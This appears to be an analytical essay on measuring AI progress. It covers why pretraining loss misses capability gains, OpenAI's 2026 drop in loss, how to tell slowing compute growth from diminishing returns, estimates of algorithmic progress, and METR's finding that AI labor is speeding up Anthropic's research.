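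GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. OpenAI released them eleven months apart, so the gain on Epoch's index is about 20 points a year. Anyone who watched only the loss would have reported a plateau during one of the fastest periods of progress on record. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 on Anthropic's index, up from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

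*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. This training comes after pretraining and, as Kaplan points out, doesn't affect the loss. Writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news. A chart of loss therefore doesn't show two of the main ways models have improved since 2024.

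Loss is still informative about pretraining. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss has a score about 10 points higher. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Even for a single question, the loss doesn't determine the score. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 40%. The model picks that answer if the three wrong answers have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%. The right answer contributes 0.92 to the loss in both cases.

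Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models can improve while their loss stays flat. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores for such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that share also held for the leading companies, their models could gain about 7 of the usual 14 points a year with no improvement in loss. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if companies could improve their models only after pretraining.

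### The sudden drop in OpenAI's loss

The figures OpenAI published can also overstate progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

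Between those two models, the ECI rose by 27 points. The record ECI score then stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year through February and on to June 2026. The loss therefore showed something like a plateau followed by an explosion, but the ECI, a broader measure, showed neither.

These charts also have dates along the bottom, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute, because a sudden increase in compute could produce a sudden drop in loss without any change in the scaling law.

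Compute alone probably doesn't explain this drop. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 0.034. OpenAI associates its breakthrough results in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76, which is another 0.116 lower. Even if each further tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by another 0.034, reaching 0.76 would take 3.4 such increases, or about 2,600 times GPT-4.5's compute, whereas OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. This estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the change hid half of GPT-4.5's gain, reaching 0.76 would take about 50 times GPT-4.5's compute, which is still a lot for less than two years.

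Better methods are one likely cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during that time, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated improvements and spare compute all at once. The timing fits, although gw presents this as the leading explanation, not as established. Compute also seems to be only part of the explanation at Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

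The test text is another possible cause. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so leaks into the training data are unlikely to distort it. But a company that trained on more code would lower this loss even if its models improved at nothing else. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. Anthropic uses different text and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

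OpenAI could narrow the causes by publishing the training compute next to each loss. If the 2026 models lay on the curve that fits the earlier ones, extra compute would be enough to explain the drop. If they lay well below it, better methods or a different mix of training data would be more likely explanations. A second test on private text other than code would help tell those two apart.

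## Separating slower growth in inputs from diminishing returns

If progress on the ECI really has slowed from 14 points a year to about 6.5, and none of the earlier checks accounts for the change, companies may be adding compute more slowly than before, or the same increase in compute may now bring a smaller gain. A chart of scores against dates looks the same in both cases, but only in the first would returning to the earlier rate of compute growth restore the earlier pace.

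To tell the two apart, an analyst can extend the last section's formula for scores and compute to several inputs:

pace = b₁·log₁₀(G₁) + b₂·log₁₀(G₂) + … + m

Each G is the factor by which one input grows in a year, and each b is the return to that input, in points per tenfold increase. The last term, m, is what better methods add when the inputs stay the same.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year (log₁₀ 4.5 = 0.65) and accounts for all 14 points of the yearly gain, each tenfold increase in compute adds 21.4 points. With the same return, if compute only doubles each year, the gain falls to 21.4 × 0.30, or about 6.5 points a year. If better methods instead produced half of the original gain, their 7 points continue while compute's 7 shrink to about 3, so the total falls only to about 10.

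Diminishing returns can produce the same slowdown. If compute keeps growing 4.5-fold but each tenfold increase now adds only 9.9 points, the pace is again 6.5 points.

### Which inputs to measure

Compute per training run has the longest public record. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models (90% interval, fourfold to sixfold). Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which together give about the same growth in compute (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2).

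But an average since 2020 can hide a recent change. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that abilities improved over one recent year without much growth in training compute.

Training runs also use a small part of companies' compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that a tenth of the compute for research and development (R&D) goes to training and the rest to experiments. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

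| Input | Latest growth estimate | What the estimate omits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | 5-fold a year since 2020 | Experiments, and any recent change of pace |
| Compute for reinforcement learning | No reliable public trend | – |
| Spending on compute | 4-fold a year at Anthropic, 3-fold at OpenAI | The split between research and customers |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold a year since 2023 | How well companies use the chips |
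| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Who gets the chips |
| Staff | 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI | Help from AI |
| AI labor | No agreed unit | – |

The most recent figures are for spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

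One source of growth in compute, longer training runs, may soon weaken. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the longest to reach that limit around 2027. If companies didn't make up for this with more chips, compute per run would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, which would cut compute's contribution to progress by a fifth.

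The other is the supply of chips. The leading companies use a minority of the world's AI compute, so for now their compute can grow faster than the total, as Epoch AI explains. Suppose they use a fifth of the total, and their compute grows 4.5-fold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Their share would reach 36% after one year, 65% after two and 100% during the third. After that, their compute could grow only 2.5-fold a year, and if progress came purely from compute, a pace of 14 points would fall to 8.5. Faster chip production could prevent this, but the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

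AI labor is the hardest input to measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone would still have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

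Anthropic has begun to publish more direct measures. It says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's R&D compute in one week of July (*Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). These are single readings, but outsiders could calculate growth rates if Anthropic repeated them every quarter.

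### Estimating progress in methods

Researchers usually express progress in methods as a reduction in the compute needed. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the compute, they have improved threefold. Multiplying this factor by the actual compute gives "effective compute".

Nobody observes the contribution of better methods directly, so researchers calculate it as the progress left over after subtracting what compute explains. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute makes a time horizon 2.8 times as long. At that return, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the horizon to grow 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months). If actual compute grows fourfold, better methods must account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

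Any error in the other figures ends up in the remainder. If compute grew only twofold, the factor attributed to methods would be 7, and if compute grew eightfold, it would be 1.7. The remainder also includes unmeasured AI labor and training aimed at the benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, but its 95% interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold.

Other studies disagree even more. Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess, including later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Many estimates depend on a handful of data points, because few models have both a known training compute and a score on a test that stayed useful for years. One estimation method assumes that all companies' techniques are equally good at any given date, and correcting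 this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

One direct comparison implies a narrower range, with the compute needed for a given level of performance falling two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU.

Some apparent progress in methods may depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A company that keeps enlarging its models therefore gets a growing efficiency gain from an old invention, but the gain stops growing when the models stop growing. If much of m comes from such gains, a compute slowdown lowers m too, and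 the pace of 10 points in the first example is too optimistic. Gains from better training data, which Epoch AI considers another large part of the remainder, might slow less.

### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that new methods come entirely from experiments, which also need compute. Let A be the quality of methods and E the compute for experiments. In their model,

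dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both parts of effective compute then depend on compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are rates on a logarithmic scale, so going from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year counts as a halving.

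Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecasts use OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In these forecasts, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

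To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of downloadable models that each share training methods across several sizes. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but levelled off slightly at the top. When they allowed for this bend, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to even a slight bend, and two families are hardly enough to confirm one.

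The simple rule has predicted too little progress so far. METR's doubling time fell from seven months in the period studied to about 3.6 months in November 2026. In the model, this would require compute growth to rise from roughly 3.3-fold to 10-fold a year. With better chips, OpenAI's threefold growth in spending increases its compute only about 4.5-fold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold growth increases its compute about sixfold. METR's new tasks explain part of the gap. The rest must come from higher returns, better methods or AI labor, which the model leaves out.

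Reinforcement learning could have raised the returns temporarily. As the section on S-curves explained, the compute spent on it can grow faster than a company's total compute only until it takes up a large share of that total. Since the first reasoning models, the ECI has risen 14 points a year, 8 more than before. If reinforcement learning supplied those 8 points while its compute grew 40-fold a year, they would shrink to 3 once that growth fell to fourfold, and the ECI would rise only 9 points a year.

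There was no sign of this by November 2026. The argument may be right but early, because the surge seems to have reached companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace on the ECI roughly doubled only in late 2025, which could be the same surge arriving later. In that case, the slowdown would come once the last leading company had used up this source of growth.

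### The unseen input at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic points to another cause, AI systems that do research. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

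Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. So nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speed-up began could still be right.

If METR is right, the growth in AI labor must be much larger than the growth in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster methods must advance to double the rate of progress while compute grows as before. If methods normally supply half of progress and compute the other half, methods must advance three times as fast. If methods supply two-thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast.

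New methods need both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so advancing two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. An outsider who tracked only training compute and headcount would have missed nearly all of this.

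Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less than half of the credit. In the model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. A company whose researchers become ten times as productive has good reason to run ten times as many experiments. If it does, AI labor accounts for 55% of the extra progress and compute for 45%, so METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI labor and 36% for compute.

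METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of compute. But Tadepalli infers the extra experiments from Anthropic's incentives, and if additional compute was scarce or expensive, Anthropic would have added less of it. Some of the 36% would also be an indirect effect of AI, since without AI the company would have had less reason to run the extra experiments.

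The speed-up is less clear in public data. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, and that the steeper trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits well. Mythos is in a larger class of models than its predecessors, so a jump could be a one-time gain from size.

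Even people with internal data can disagree about how far this has gone. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

Outsiders may not notice when an input they can't observe stops growing. If AI labor levelled off, perhaps because experiments ran short of compute, progress would slow even though training compute and headcount grew as before. Outsiders would probably blame diminishing returns, although the return to each input had not changed.

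### Testing the return to compute

The quickest check is to divide the gain in score by the growth in compute, before and after the suspected slowdown. The table does this for two-year periods in which compute drives all progress.

| Period | Growth in compute | Gain in score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20-fold | 28 points | 21 |
| After, if inputs slowed | 4-fold | 13 points | 21 |
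| After, if returns fell | 20-fold | 13 points | 10 |

The answer is only as reliable as the compute figures. If the fourfold growth could be anything from twofold to eightfold, the second row's gain per tenfold increase in compute could be anything from 14 to 43 points.

Better methods cause a less obvious error. Suppose they add 7 points a year throughout, while compute growth slows to twofold a year and the return to compute halves. The total gain over two years is then 17 points, or 29 per tenfold increase in compute, up from 21 before. The check would seem to show rising returns even though the return to compute had halved, because it divides the same gain from better methods by a much smaller increase in compute.

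Comparing models at equal compute avoids this. Suppose that in 2026 a company trains a small model and another with ten times the compute, and they score 120 and 131. Two years later it trains another pair with the same amounts of compute, and they score 134 and 145. Better methods have added 14 points at each amount of compute, and ten times the compute still adds 11. If the second pair scored 134 and 139 instead, methods would still have added 14 points for the small model, but the gain from ten times the compute would have fallen from 11 points to 5.

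Outsiders can do this with families of downloadable models, as Whitfill and colleagues did for a single date. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can distort the results. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the original BERT model with about 3% of its training compute. Someone who ignored the compute used to train BERT would greatly overestimate the progress in methods.

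### If spending recovers

A recovery in spending would provide another test. If slower growth in inputs caused the fall from 14 points a year to 6.5, the old pace should return once compute again grows 4.5-fold a year. This would take time because companies would first have to build the data centers. If returns had fallen instead, compute would already be growing 4.5-fold a year, and regaining 14 points a year would require 26-fold annual growth. Anthropic's delayed training run is too short to provide this test.

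Diminishing returns are hard to separate from slower growth in inputs because they can cause it. At the old return, gaining 14 points a year takes 4.5 times as much compute each year, and with chips improving by 49% a year, companies have to triple their spending annually. At the lower return, they would have to raise it about 17-fold. No company could do that for long, so companies would increase compute more slowly, and the data would show a slowdown in inputs that falling returns had caused.

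Spending can also slow while returns hold steady, because the total becomes unaffordable. Compute costs rose to 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If spending on compute quadrupled over the next year and revenue only doubled, compute would cost 116% of revenue. Revenue had been more than doubling each year, however. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026.

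When compute growth slows, the return to compute over the previous year or two can indicate why. If the return was steady, the likely cause is a shortage of money, chips or electricity, and progress should recover when the shortage ends. If the return was already falling, companies may have cut back because the gains no longer justified the cost, and cheaper chips or new investors would restore only part of the earlier pace of progress.
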